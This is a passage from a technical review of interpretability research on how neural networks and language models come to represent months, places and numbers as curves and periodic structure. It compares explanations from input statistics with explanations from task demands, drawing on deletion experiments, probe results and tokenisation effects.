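On its own, the belief-state theory doesn't explain most of the curves. A belief state that assigns probability 1 to one hidden state is a corner of the triangle or of its higher-dimensional equivalent, and all the corners are equally far apart. A model that has counted exactly 42 characters in a line must distinguish that count from 43 and from 142, but the theory gives no reason to put 42 closer to 43 than to 142. That closeness must come from something else, such as uncertainty about the count, a shortage of dimensions, or a later operation that works better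 when neighbouring counts are close.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) separates the world from the task more explicitly. Its small transformers read the first few moves of a 20-step random walk on a grid and predict the next move. In one version the walk must return to its starting point, in another it must end at one of two other points, and in a third it must also avoid obstacles. In all three versions, the current position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict the rest of the walk.

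In each case, the first attention layer gives each move a vector, with opposite moves pointing in opposite directions, and averages these vectors. The result is the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. This representation was nearly the same in networks trained on different versions, with similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1 for the best-trained ones. The next layer adapted it to each version's rules, and the similarity dropped sharply. Early layers can therefore share a map that the specific task does not determine, while the representations in later layers depend on it.

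The experiment also included 60 recurrent networks, which read the moves one at a time without attention. They predicted equally well but mixed the position with other information instead of representing it separately. The data and the task were the same, so neither can explain the difference between the two architectures. Fu and colleagues likewise report for number embeddings that data, architecture and optimiser must all align before different models converge on the same geometry.

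### Two ways to separate the explanations

Experiments that change one thing at a time can keep the disagreement from becoming purely verbal. For example, researchers can train a network on the same data with a different objective. If a curve comes from the statistics of the inputs, it should still appear.

The months circle does appear in small models, including word-embedding models, Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder and their word-listing transformer. But the three training objectives are more alike than they look, because they all reward a model for capturing which words occur together. A harder test would use the same text with an objective that doesn't reward capturing co-occurrence.

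*SEMASIA* (2026) describes networks with the same encoder design, trained on the same three image collections. Those trained to classify the images formed well-defined clusters, but those trained to reconstruct them did not. This is good evidence that an objective can shape a representation, but it concerns clusters, not curves. The classifiers also had more information to learn from, because they received labels that the other networks didn't.

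The second option is to keep the inputs and change the correct answers. If a curve comes from the task, it should change when the answers do. For example, Gromov predicts that the waves follow a² and b² when the task is to add squares. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) reports a similar effect with computer-generated images of simple shapes, whose size, rotation and position vary independently. The directions to which a network's representation was most sensitive changed with the property the network had to learn.

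The most detailed example is Park (2026), *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. Park gave 5,075 real cities arbitrary code names and trained transformers on seven geometric tasks about them, without showing the transformers the coordinates. A network trained only on distances arranged the cities in thread-like structures, one trained only on angles formed a two-dimensional surface, and one trained only on compass directions formed separate clusters. For most tasks, a linear probe could still recover the coordinates, so networks with the same information arranged it in very different shapes.

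Training on several tasks reduced these differences. Networks trained on two or three tasks had similar representations even when they shared no tasks, with an average similarity of about 0.85 in the later layers. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the principal components showed a recognisable world map. A language model makes many kinds of prediction about the same words, so a shape that many tasks share may be hard to trace to any one of them.

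Park describes the seven tasks as the "data generation process" because each one produces the text on which the network trains. A training example contains two city codes and their distance, and the distance is more text to predict. The same experiment can therefore be described as showing the influence of the task or the influence of the data. The result is informative because the cities stayed the same while the answers changed.

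Data statistics and task are hard to separate in language models because each token is first a prediction target and then an input, so changing the targets also changes the text. Researchers could come close to separating them by keeping sentences such as "five months after November is April" in the training text but leaving the last word out of the training loss. The co-occurrence counts would stay the same, but the model would no longer be trained directly to get that sum right.

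### How much freedom a task leaves

We may be able to infer little about a network's internal geometry even from a complete description of its task. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves this for networks with one hidden layer.

In a ReLU network, you can double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out. The output stays the same for every input, but the neuron's activity doubles, so it contributes more to the geometry. You can also add a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, which can respond to anything without affecting the output. By combining such changes, Theiss and colleagues constructed networks that compute exactly the same function but have almost unrelated patterns of similarity between inputs. They also found networks that compute different functions with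 very similar patterns.

The freedom grows with the number of neurons up to a limit that is the same whatever function the network computes. If the network has enough input dimensions relative to the number of inputs, its similarities can come arbitrarily close to any chosen pattern, or to that pattern's exact opposite.

This weakens any argument that goes directly from "the network adds modulo 113" to "its numbers must lie on a circle". But the proof doesn't show which of the possible networks training finds. Theiss and colleagues also show that choosing the network with the smallest total squared weights can remove the freedom. Neurons that contribute nothing disappear, and the remaining features count in proportion to their contribution to the output. Under some further conditions, only one geometry is left.

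In practice, the pressure towards small weights often comes from weight decay, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* estimates how much is needed to favour a circle in modular addition. Spreading the p answers evenly through p − 1 dimensions fits the training examples slightly better than a circle does, but this advantage stays below a fixed amount as p grows. The circle needs smaller weights, and the difference in weight size grows in proportion to p. The circle is therefore the better solution only when weight decay exceeds a threshold that falls roughly as 1/p. This threshold can't explain Gromov's network, which learned waves without weight decay.

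## The months circle when the statistics are changed

If co-occurrence statistics produce the months circle, changing those statistics should change the circle. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence between two months from their Wikipedia statistics, but the circle remained, with the months in the right order. They argue that the circle doesn't depend on the months appearing together, because thousands of other words also vary with the time of year.

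### Deleting the month pairs

According to their appendix, Karkada and colleagues changed the statistics by editing M\*, the table of normalised co-occurrences. They replaced the probability of each pair of months with the value expected by chance, which sets 144 entries to 0, including the twelve that pair a month with itself. The table covers 25,000 words, so it has 625 million entries. They then computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors directly from the edited table. Their abstract describes the change as "removing all sentences in which two months co-occur", but they did not cut any sentences or train a new model on the remaining text.

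The principal components of these vectors still show the months in a circle, excluding May, which has a separate problem. The dot products between the month vectors also closely match the co-occurrences that Karkada and colleagues deleted, so the rest of the table contains enough information to reconstruct the missing block.

Editing the table removes month pairs that would remain if every sentence containing two months were deleted, because the counting window ignores punctuation and can pair months from neighbouring sentences. The edit also preserves the months' links to other words. Deleting a sentence about snow between December and February, for example, would weaken the links between "snow" and both months.

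Other researchers have removed sentences from the training text and retrained the model, but to study analogies instead of months. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) started with most of a web corpus of three billion tokens. For each relation, such as that between a country and its capital, they deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair and trained word2vec on the rest. Average accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 51.9% to 43.7%. When they instead deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's whole vocabulary, accuracy fell to 41.2%. Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer, but adding other sentences to make up for this raised accuracy only from 41.2% to 42.7%.

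So most of the structure also survives a real cut, at least for analogies. But the direct pairs still matter for some relations. Accuracy on world capitals fell by more than a third, from 49.4% to 31.3%.

### Time of year as a hidden variable

Karkada and colleagues explain the surviving circle with a model in which the time of year is a hidden variable. "Ski" is more common in passages about winter, and "beach" in passages about summer. Each word i has a time of year t_i at which it is most common, and its probability at time t is

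P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i)).

The function g is highest at 0, falls off on both sides and averages to 0 over the year. The model assumes that once you know the time of year, the presence of one word tells you nothing more about the presence of another. Averaging over the year then gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) (1 + K(t_i − t_j)),

where K(Δ) is the average over the year of g(u) g(u + Δ). Co-occurrence depends only on how far apart in the year the two words peak. Translation symmetry, which the earlier theorem had to assume, follows from the hidden variable, and it applies to every seasonal word as well as the months.

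A small example shows why deleting the month pairs has so little effect. Suppose there are 1,000 seasonal words, including the twelve months, with peaks spread evenly over the year. Each word's frequency follows a cosine wave, from 50% above average at its peak to 50% below average six months later. Two words that peak together then co-occur 12.5% more often than chance, and two that peak six months apart co-occur 12.5% less often. If the entries of the table are these deviations from chance, the two leading eigenvectors are waves that complete one cycle per year, each with an eigenvalue of 0.125 × 1,000 / 2 = 62.5.

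Suppose we set the 144 month entries to 0. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue can move by more than the largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of the change to the matrix, which is 0.125 × 12 / 2 = 0.75. This is tiny compared with 62.5.

The months also stay in position. January's entry in an eigenvector is a sum of all the words' entries, weighted by January's row of the table. Deleting the month pairs removes twelve terms from that sum and leaves the other 988, including those for "ski" and "beach". In the example, the circle shrinks by about 1%.

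Real months co-occur far more strongly than this, so deleting their co-occurrences is a bigger change. But no entry of M\* can exceed 2 in absolute value, so zeroing the months' twelve-by-twelve block can't move any eigenvalue by more than 24, while the seasonal eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The argument is exact only in the limit of a very large vocabulary, so it doesn't establish that 25,000 words are enough, but the Wikipedia test suggests that they are.

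Real text also has many patterns unrelated to the seasons, such as gender or the difference between singular and plural. Karkada and colleagues extended the model to include such properties and showed that the seasonal waves remain separate eigenvectors, assuming that the season and the other properties affect co-occurrence independently.

### Which words are enough

If the explanation is right, seasonal words should be able to restore the circle and other words should not. To test this, Karkada and colleagues reduced the table to the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, with all the month pairs still set to 0. The months again formed a circle in the right order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which are about equally common near every month, the months had no clear order.

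Ten words are enough to keep the months in a circle, though the circle may shrink. The argument above relied on hundreds of words because it required the circle to stay the same size. In the example, twelve evenly spread seasonal words would keep the months in a circle with about two-thirds of the original radius.

Karkada and colleagues chose their seasonal words by how strongly each word's vector lined up with the vectors for a particular part of the year. The selection therefore used the months themselves, which could exaggerate how easy the reconstruction is. When they drew helper words at random from the vocabulary, the error still fell as they added more, but more slowly than with the 100 most seasonal words. Information about the seasons seems to be spread thinly over much of the vocabulary.

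The edit leaves the seasonal symmetry in place. "Ski", for example, is still more common near December than near August. The test therefore rules out that the circle depends on the months appearing together, but it doesn't test whether the circle depends on this symmetry, which Karkada and colleagues consider its cause. It also isn't evidence against the task-demand view of language models, because nobody trained a language model on the edited statistics.

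The input-statistics view predicts that a language model would still learn a months circle if researchers removed every passage naming two months from its training data. Finding a circle in that experiment therefore wouldn't show that it comes from something other than text statistics.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

The circle survives because the word vectors have far fewer dimensions than the table has rows. In the example with 1,000 words, the deletion creates two additional eigenvectors, concentrated on the months, with eigenvalues of about −0.74. They cancel the seasonal pattern inside the month block, so its entries are 0. A model with only two dimensions keeps the two large seasonal waves and omits these small corrections. The dot product of January's vector with itself is then 0.122, close to the 0.125 in the table before the deletion.

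A model with enough dimensions can also store the exceptions. Under the assumptions of the original theorem, the dot products between months would then equal the edited entries, which are all 0, and the circle would disappear. Karkada and colleagues used 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, or 4% of the maximum, and they claim robustness only for "moderate" dimensions. They do not show at what dimension the circle of months breaks down.

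There is some evidence of such a breakdown for analogies. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) similarly edited Wikipedia statistics, setting the co-occurrences of the pairs in each analogy to 0. Accuracy hardly changed at moderate dimensions, but at high dimensions the edit added noisy eigenvectors to the word vectors, and the analogies eventually failed.

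It is hard to say what counts as a low dimension for a language model. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, less than 1% of its vocabulary size of 256,000 tokens. By that measure, the model is well within the range where the circle should survive. But its later layers can also respond to combinations of words, so the width of the residual stream does not limit the model to the leading eigenvectors of a pairwise table.

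### "May" and the US states

Some words depart from the ideal pattern even when the statistics are unedited. The clearest case is "May", which is also a common verb. Karkada and colleagues converted the text to lower case, so the month and the verb share one row of the table. The verb's co-occurrences pull the vector for "may" away from its place on the circle, so the researchers excluded the word when computing the principal components. They didn't need to exclude it in the test with ten seasonal words, presumably because that small table contained none of the words that usually accompany the verb.

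Storan and colleagues instead separated "May" the month from "may" the verb before counting. In their vectors, the median step between neighbouring months is 31 degrees around the circle, compared with 30 for even spacing. In the plane of the second harmonic, the median step is 66 degrees, compared with 60 for even spacing.

The distorted position of "may" is good evidence that word vectors follow the statistics, even where the result would be inconvenient for adding months.

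A language model can use context to tell the two senses of "May" apart. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of the months, May stayed out of place through all the layers. When they used the prompt "The month of the year is May", May started out of place but moved towards its position on the circle from layer to layer.

This correction is compatible with both views. In contexts that are clearly about dates, May has much the same statistics as the other months, so a model that learned separate statistics for each context would put it on the circle. Training could also have favoured the correction if later layers need May in its proper place to calculate with dates. Karkada and colleagues list the effect as something their theory doesn't yet explain.

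The US states are irregular in a different way, because they are unevenly spaced. The theory's wave formulas require evenly spaced words, such as months or years. For the 48 contiguous states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the distance between two states' centres. They then built the corresponding table and found its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors still vary slowly across the map, though they are not exact waves.

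The word vectors and Gemma's internal vectors show similar slow patterns, although the comparison is by eye. Karkada and colleagues also chose the model's two constants by eye, but they report that the predicted patterns hardly depend on them. They omitted Gemma's first component because it mainly separated states whose names have two tokens, such as West Virginia, from the rest. Word vectors with fewer dimensions matched the map better than vectors with more, which fits the idea that low-dimensional vectors keep the broad pattern and lose the exceptions.

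The states show that the theory doesn't need a regular grid, but their uneven spacing doesn't break the symmetry because co-occurrence in the model still depends only on distance. "May" breaks the symmetry for one of the twelve months, and the two world wars break it for a few of the historical years. In both cases, a local disturbance in the statistics produces a local distortion in the vectors, as the input-statistics view predicts. Neither disturbance is large enough to show what happens when the whole cycle is disrupted.

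### How to break the symmetry

A stronger test would retrain a model on text in which the seasonal pattern is distorted, but some simple ways of doing this would not distinguish between the two views. Swapping "April" and "October" throughout the text would exchange the names in both the statistics and the sentences about adding months, so the model should learn the same circle with those two labels exchanged. Replacing each mention of a month with one chosen at random would destroy the seasonal pattern, but it would also make sentences about adding months meaningless, so both views would predict that the circle disappears.

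A useful experiment would distort the seasonal pattern in the training data but leave the arithmetic intact. For example, researchers could try to break the statistical link between December and January. They would have to remove passages that connect the end of the year to its beginning, but words such as "snow" would still link the two months indirectly. They could replace these words with invented ones in passages about January to March, so that early and late winter no longer shared a vocabulary. The months would then form a sequence with two ends, like the historical years, and Karkada and colleagues' theory would predict an open horseshoe instead of a circle.

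The training text would still include sentences such as "two months after December is February", and a model that learned to add months would still benefit from a closed circle. These sentences would restore a few December–February pairs to the counts, but the deletion test suggests that a few direct pairs make little difference to the leading eigenvectors. An open curve despite these sentences would support the input-statistics view. If the circle closed only when the arithmetic sentences were present, that would support the task-demand view.

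Before training a model, researchers could count co-occurrences in the altered text and compute the eigenvectors to check whether the distortion was large enough to open the circle. They would also need a comparison model trained on text with a similar number of replaced words but an intact seasonal cycle, in case the unnatural text alone disrupted the representation.

The two-layer transformer in which Prieto and colleagues found a circle of months would be convenient to start with because its vocabulary is only 16,000 words. But it is trained only to list earlier words, so we could use it to test whether distorted statistics distort the circle, though not whether arithmetic can restore it. The second test would require the model to learn to add months, which GPT-2 did not learn to do from ordinary text.

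### A ring planted in generated text

No one appears to have published this experiment with the months of the year. The nearest attempt adds a new cyclic pattern to text instead of distorting an existing one. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents and added one of eight unrelated directions to the model's internal vectors at each token. The active direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring whose order had no basis in the directions themselves. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on the text alone.

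For each of the eight states, Jerpelea averaged the new model's internal vectors over the tokens written in that state. In some of the later layers, the averages formed a ring in the correct order on the first two principal components. This could have been an artefact, because vectors that retain information about recent text will carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea repeated the analysis using only the text before each document's first switch, the ring disappeared from the first two components.

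A weaker ring remained in other directions. At layer 11, a circle in the planted order explained 38% of the variation among the eight averages, more than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The average over all orders is always two-sevenths, or about 29%, so the planted order stands out more by its rank than by the size of the effect.

The most useful comparison is with a second model, trained on text in which each switch was equally likely to lead to any of the other seven states. Its training text contained the same eight directions for the same lengths of time, but the model showed no bias toward the ring order. This suggests that the order of the switches in the text caused the difference between the two models. Neither model had to do arithmetic with the states.

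This supports the input-statistics view in a transformer trained to predict the next token, which the edited Wikipedia table could not do. But knowing which states are neighbours also helps the model predict what comes after a switch, so the ring could reflect either co-occurrence or the demands of prediction. Jerpelea calls the evidence correlational because the study did not intervene on the ring. One proposed follow-up would come closer to the missing test by using concepts that already resemble one another, such as colours, and making the text move between them in an order that conflicts with their resemblance.

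## Numbers: what survives shuffled text and what arithmetic training adds

Fu and colleagues trained language models on ordinary text with altered numbers, and other models only on addition. No one has yet run both kinds of experiment for the months of the year. They found that the periodic structure in number embeddings has two parts. Almost any text produces the first, while the second depends on the information about numbers in the text, on the network's architecture and, in models that only add, on how the tokeniser splits the digits.

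### Periods that are already in the counts

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) put GPT-2-XL's embeddings for the numbers 0 to 520 in order and measured how strongly they vary at each period. The variation peaked at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Such peaks are called Fourier spikes, and other pretrained models had similar ones. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) later compared eight models from three families and found that the same 63 frequencies ranked highest in every model. They found no such agreement for randomly chosen word pieces.

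Fu and colleagues found spikes at the same periods in the raw counts of numbers in the training text. This is a simpler explanation for the shared periods than that every model has learned the same useful way of handling numbers.

The likely reason is that people favour round numbers. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, because those waves fit a whole number of times into ten steps. If multiples of 10 are unusually common, all five waves appear. Extra multiples of 5 strengthen the waves of period 5 and 2.5, and extra even numbers strengthen the wave of period 2. The resulting periods are close to those found in GPT-2-XL.

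A model has to learn how common each token is, so its embeddings can acquire these periods from frequency alone. The months circle comes from a different statistic, since Karkada and colleagues' table largely corrects for word frequency.

The spikes are widespread. Fu and colleagues found them in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other architectures, and in older word vectors such as GloVe. There is at least one exception. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, report that the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, barely show the wave pattern, although those of the smaller OLMo 2 models do. OLMo 2 32B still gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. So a model can do arithmetic well without clear waves in its embeddings, and training on ordinary text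 doesn't guarantee them.

### Why a spike is not enough

A spike at period 10 means that the embeddings vary with the last digit on average, but you may still be unable to tell a number's last digit from its embedding. To test whether you can, Fu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of some numbers and used it to predict the other numbers' remainders after division by T. If the probe works, the residue classes (sets of numbers with the same remainder) are separable in the model's embeddings.

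They tested the probe on new numbers. This matters because their own models have 1,000 number vectors in 1,024 dimensions, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labels, including random ones.

Random guessing is right half the time for T = 2 but only a tenth of the time for T = 10. To make the scores comparable, they use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

The paper multiplies κ by 100, so a probe at chance scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100. A probe that gets the last digit right 55% of the time scores 50.

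They also proved that a spike does not guarantee separable classes, using embeddings with only one dimension. Write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T below n. Then set

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

For the numbers 0 to 24, with T = 5 and A = 1, the number 17 has r = 2 and m = 3. If B = 0.1, its embedding is 2.3, and the embeddings of the other numbers with remainder 2 lie between 2.0 and 2.4. Those with remainder 3 lie between 3.0 and 3.4. The five classes form five tight clusters, and a linear classifier separates them perfectly.

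If B = 5, then e(n) = n, and the remainders run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1 and so on along the line. A linear classifier can divide a line into at most five stretches, one for each remainder, so it can label at most 9 of the 25 numbers correctly. But the total power at period 5 and its harmonics is 50 in both cases, because B doesn't affect the differences between the class averages.

A plain number line has power at every period, so in this small example its power at period 5 doesn't stand out as a peak. A larger example from Fu and colleagues avoids this problem. With 1,000 numbers, T = 10 and A = 5, the spike at period 10 is visible and equally high for B = 0.03 and B = 31, but a linear classifier is nearly perfect in the first case and right about 11% of the time in the second.

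The same thing can happen in 1,024 dimensions. The spike measures how far apart the class averages are, but a probe's ability to separate the classes also depends on how much the numbers within each class vary and whether they vary in the same directions as the averages. The power spectrum adds up all the dimensions, so it contains no information about direction.

### Altering the numbers in the text

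For the main experiments, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters on ten billion tokens of educational web pages. They used the Llama 3 tokeniser, which gives each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, so nothing in the input itself shows that 17 and 27 end in the same digit. They then limited what the model could learn about numbers in four ways:

- **Resampling.** They replaced every number with one drawn at random, according to how common each number is overall.
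- **Swapping.** They replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts. The numbers still followed one another in realistic sequences but no longer had anything to do with the words around them.
- **Isolating.** They left the text unchanged but divided it into segments with at most one, two or eight numbers each, and blocked attention between segments.
- **Shortening.** They cut the text into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens, which the model processed separately.

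The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 hardly changed in any of these conditions, but the probe's success at reading the last digit changed greatly.

| Training condition | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| 64-token windows | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| 8-token windows | 51.7 |
| 4-token windows | 47.3 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
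| 2-token windows | 40.3 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled at random | about 0 |

When the model is trained on the original text, the probe correctly predicts the last digit of about 87% of unseen numbers. After resampling, the model can learn only how common each number is. That is enough to produce the spikes but not to determine the last digit, since 10 and 910 end in the same digit but differ greatly in frequency.

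The model with one number per segment never processes two numeral tokens together, so it can't learn from written sums such as "17 + 5 = 22". Its embeddings still reach a κ of 45.0 for the last digit and 85.9 for odd versus even. A large part of the separable structure therefore forms without any arithmetic on numerals.

Even very local patterns help. With a two-token window, the model can learn only which token tends to follow which, and κ is 40.3. Ordinal endings are one plausible source of information about the last digit, since 21, 31 and 41 take "st" while 24, 34 and 44 take "th". But numbers ending in 4 and 7 both take "th", so other neighbouring tokens must carry some of this information too.

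Input statistics can therefore explain all of the spikes and roughly half of the separability. The source of the rest is less clear. Separability rises as more numbers share a segment, but text with several numbers includes dates, price lists, page ranges and sports results as well as worked sums. To find out whether the sums matter, researchers would have to remove only the arithmetic from the text and train again.

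### The same text in other networks

Changing the network while keeping the text the same has an equally large effect. Fu and colleagues used the same ten billion tokens to train an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads tokens one at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM's number embeddings have a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer's, but the probe can't recover the last digit from them at all. Their spectrum closely resembles that of the raw counts, which suggests that they contain little more than how often each number appears.

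Using 4 layers instead of 12 made no difference. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised κ from chance to 85 for odd versus even and to 39 for the last digit. The text and the prediction task stayed the same, so neither can explain the change.

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two newer recurrent designs, do nearly as well as the transformer. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, also affects the results. The transformer reaches 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2 does better with AdamW, reaching 80.1 compared with 76.7 for Muon.

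Word2vec, trained on the same text, reaches only 29.3, and vectors made directly from a table of co-occurrence counts reach 27.1. This supports the input-statistics view less strongly than the result for months, where word vectors reproduce the full circle. But the transformer with two-token windows, which also learns only from pairs of tokens, reaches 40.3. Part of the gap must therefore come from how a model uses the pairs, or from word order, which word2vec ignores, so the gap doesn't show that pairwise statistics contain too little information to reveal the last digit.

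### Training on addition alone

Fu and colleagues then trained transformers of the same size from random weights on sums written as a + b = c instead of language. They scored only the answers during training. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, so the tokeniser split most of them into groups of up to three digits. In the other, all numbers and answers were at most 999, so each was a single token.

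With nine-digit sums, the embeddings developed sharp spikes, and probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. The Muon and AdamW optimizers gave nearly identical results. The training data contained no ordinary text, where round numbers are more common, so their frequency there can't explain these spikes.

The three-digit sums produced no such structure. The spectra differed between optimisers and between random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance for every divisor. The models trained with Muon developed peaks, but at periods unrelated to the decimal system. One of the two AdamW runs learned to solve unseen sums after a long delay, as happens in modular addition. So learning to add doesn't by itself make the last digit separable in the embeddings.

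### Wrapping around at 1,000

The difference between the two versions comes from the tokeniser. Consider 412,758,640 + 305,119,725 = 717,878,365. The model writes the answer as three tokens: 717, 878 and 365. The last groups of the two inputs add up to 640 + 725 = 1,365, but the correct token is 365 and the 1 carries over. In general each output token is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000.

Splitting a long number into groups of three digits turns ordinary addition into several additions that wrap around at 1,000. In the three-digit version, no answer exceeds 999, so nothing wraps around. The same examples would be correct for addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111, so they don't favor periods that divide 1,000.

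This explains why waves that fit exactly into 1,000 steps are useful, but not why, out of hundreds of such waves, the model mainly uses a few with very short periods. Fu and colleagues argue that having to distinguish 1,000 classes at the output creates power at every period that divides 1,000. This argument isn't convincing, because the single-token model also has to distinguish up to 1,000 answers. A better reason may be that short periods correspond to small, self-contained problems. For example, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether each input is odd or even.

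Changing the base changes the remainders. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit sums in base 10, base 15 and base 16:

| Base of the sums | Remainders the probes could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | after division by 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | after division by 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

The base-15 result is the best evidence in this work for the task-demand view, because the structure changed with the arithmetic. The base-16 result is harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 each split into two smaller factors with no common divisor except 1, while 16 doesn't, and they believe this is why learning remainders for smaller divisors doesn't help in base 16. But whether a result is odd or even depends only on whether the inputs are odd or even, in base 16 as in base 10, so it remains unclear why the model didn't learn at least that distinction.

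They also trained on the same six-digit sums with two tokenisers. Training with the tokeniser that splits numbers into groups of three produced the spikes and the separable remainders, but training with the one that treats most six-digit numbers as single tokens produced neither. This isolates the effect of tokenisation better than comparing three-digit with nine-digit sums, though the second tokeniser needs close to a million number tokens, each of which appears much less often in training.

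Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested whether the input or the output tokens matter. They trained small transformers on three-digit sums and varied the input and output formats independently, representing numbers either as whole tokens or digit by digit, units first. When the model wrote its answer digit by digit, linear probes at the equals sign could read only the units digit, the one it was about to write. When it wrote the whole answer as one token, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer. The input format made little difference to this pattern.

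That fits the idea that training builds what the model needs to produce the next output token. It seems to conflict with the finding that single-token sums give no separable digits, but Fu and colleagues probed the embeddings of numbers held out from the probe's training, whereas Baeumel and colleagues probed the residual stream just before the answer. Because there were at most 1,000 possible answers, the probes Baeumel and colleagues used may partly have learned which answers end in which digit.

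The nine-digit result supports the task-demand view, because it isn't an effect of pairwise statistics. In the lower groups of long random numbers, an output token is statistically independent of each input token taken separately, as in modular addition. In single-token sums, each input token does carry information about the output, because an answer is never smaller than either input, yet those sums don't produce separable digits. The nine-digit result could still be described as an effect of data statistics in a broader sense, since tokenisation changes the training sequences.

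The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore have at least two possible origins, both due to decimal notation. People who write in base 10 favour round numbers, and a tokeniser that groups decimal digits makes sums wrap around at 1,000. Finding these periods in a pretrained model doesn't show which origin is responsible.

### Remainders after division by 3 and 7

Large pretrained models have structure that neither origin explains. Fu and colleagues applied their probe to the number embeddings of eight such models, four of which appear below. A negative κ means the probe did worse than guessing.

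| Model | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | 99.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

Neither 3 nor 7 divides 10 or 1,000, so neither a preference for round numbers nor wrapping around at 1,000 would produce these remainder classes. The 300-million-parameter models trained on ordinary text stay near chance for both divisors. Larger models may learn these remainders from text about multiples and divisibility, or because they need them to solve such problems. Nobody has run the altered-text experiments on models that large.

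### What text gives a network that learns to add

If ordinary text creates the number structure, a network that later learns arithmetic should benefit from it. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training GPT-2-XL on short addition questions with two numbers up to 260. Starting from pretrained weights, it reached 99.74% accuracy on unseen questions. The same architecture trained from random weights reached 94.44% and was often off by one, and neither its embeddings nor its intermediate predictions had the spikes.

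The effect was much larger in GPT-2 small. It reached only 53.95% when trained from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained embeddings, kept those fixed and trained everything else from random weights, it reached 100% with all five random seeds.

All these numbers and answers were single tokens, so the lack of spikes in the networks trained from random weights fits the later finding about three-digit sums. In the pretrained networks, the periodic structure formed during training on text, and the networks then learned to use it for this addition task. Karkada and colleagues propose the same order for the months of the year, with the geometry forming before the circuits.

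Zhou and colleagues transferred the pretrained embeddings whole, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the periodic components from that of other information about numbers, including their rough size. A sharper test would remove the periodic components from the pretrained embeddings before training on the sums.

Fu and colleagues took the model trained on original text and the one trained on resampled numbers, and trained both further on six-digit and nine-digit addition. Both models started with the spikes, but only the first had separable residue classes, and it learned faster on both tasks. So the spikes alone aren't enough for a model to learn addition as fast as the first one did. But the model trained on resampled numbers also couldn't have learned which numbers are large, so the experiment doesn't show that the residue classes caused the faster learning.

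### Separable digits need not form a circle

None of the κ scores above shows that numbers lie on a circle. In the example with B = 0.1, the classes are perfectly separable although every embedding lies on a straight line. Ten clusters at right angles to one another would also be separable. Odd and even can't form a circle, because a wave of period 2 takes only two values at whole numbers, and two points lie on a line.

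A circle doesn't make every remainder separable. If the ten last digits lie in order around one circle, a linear probe can pick out each digit, but it can't separate odd from even, because they alternate around the circle. It also can't read the remainder after division by 5, because digits with the same remainder, such as 3 and 8, lie on opposite sides. Reading either of these remainders with a linear probe requires additional waves.

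The transformer trained on original text has a κ of 85.4 for the last digit but only 63.5 for the remainder after division by 5, which correspond to accuracies of about 87% and 71%. The last digit determines that remainder, so the gap reflects the geometry of the embeddings. The embeddings of numbers ending in 3 and in 8 apparently have too little in common for a linear probe to group them reliably. The probe could have grouped them easily if the embeddings had contained a strong, clean circle of period 5.

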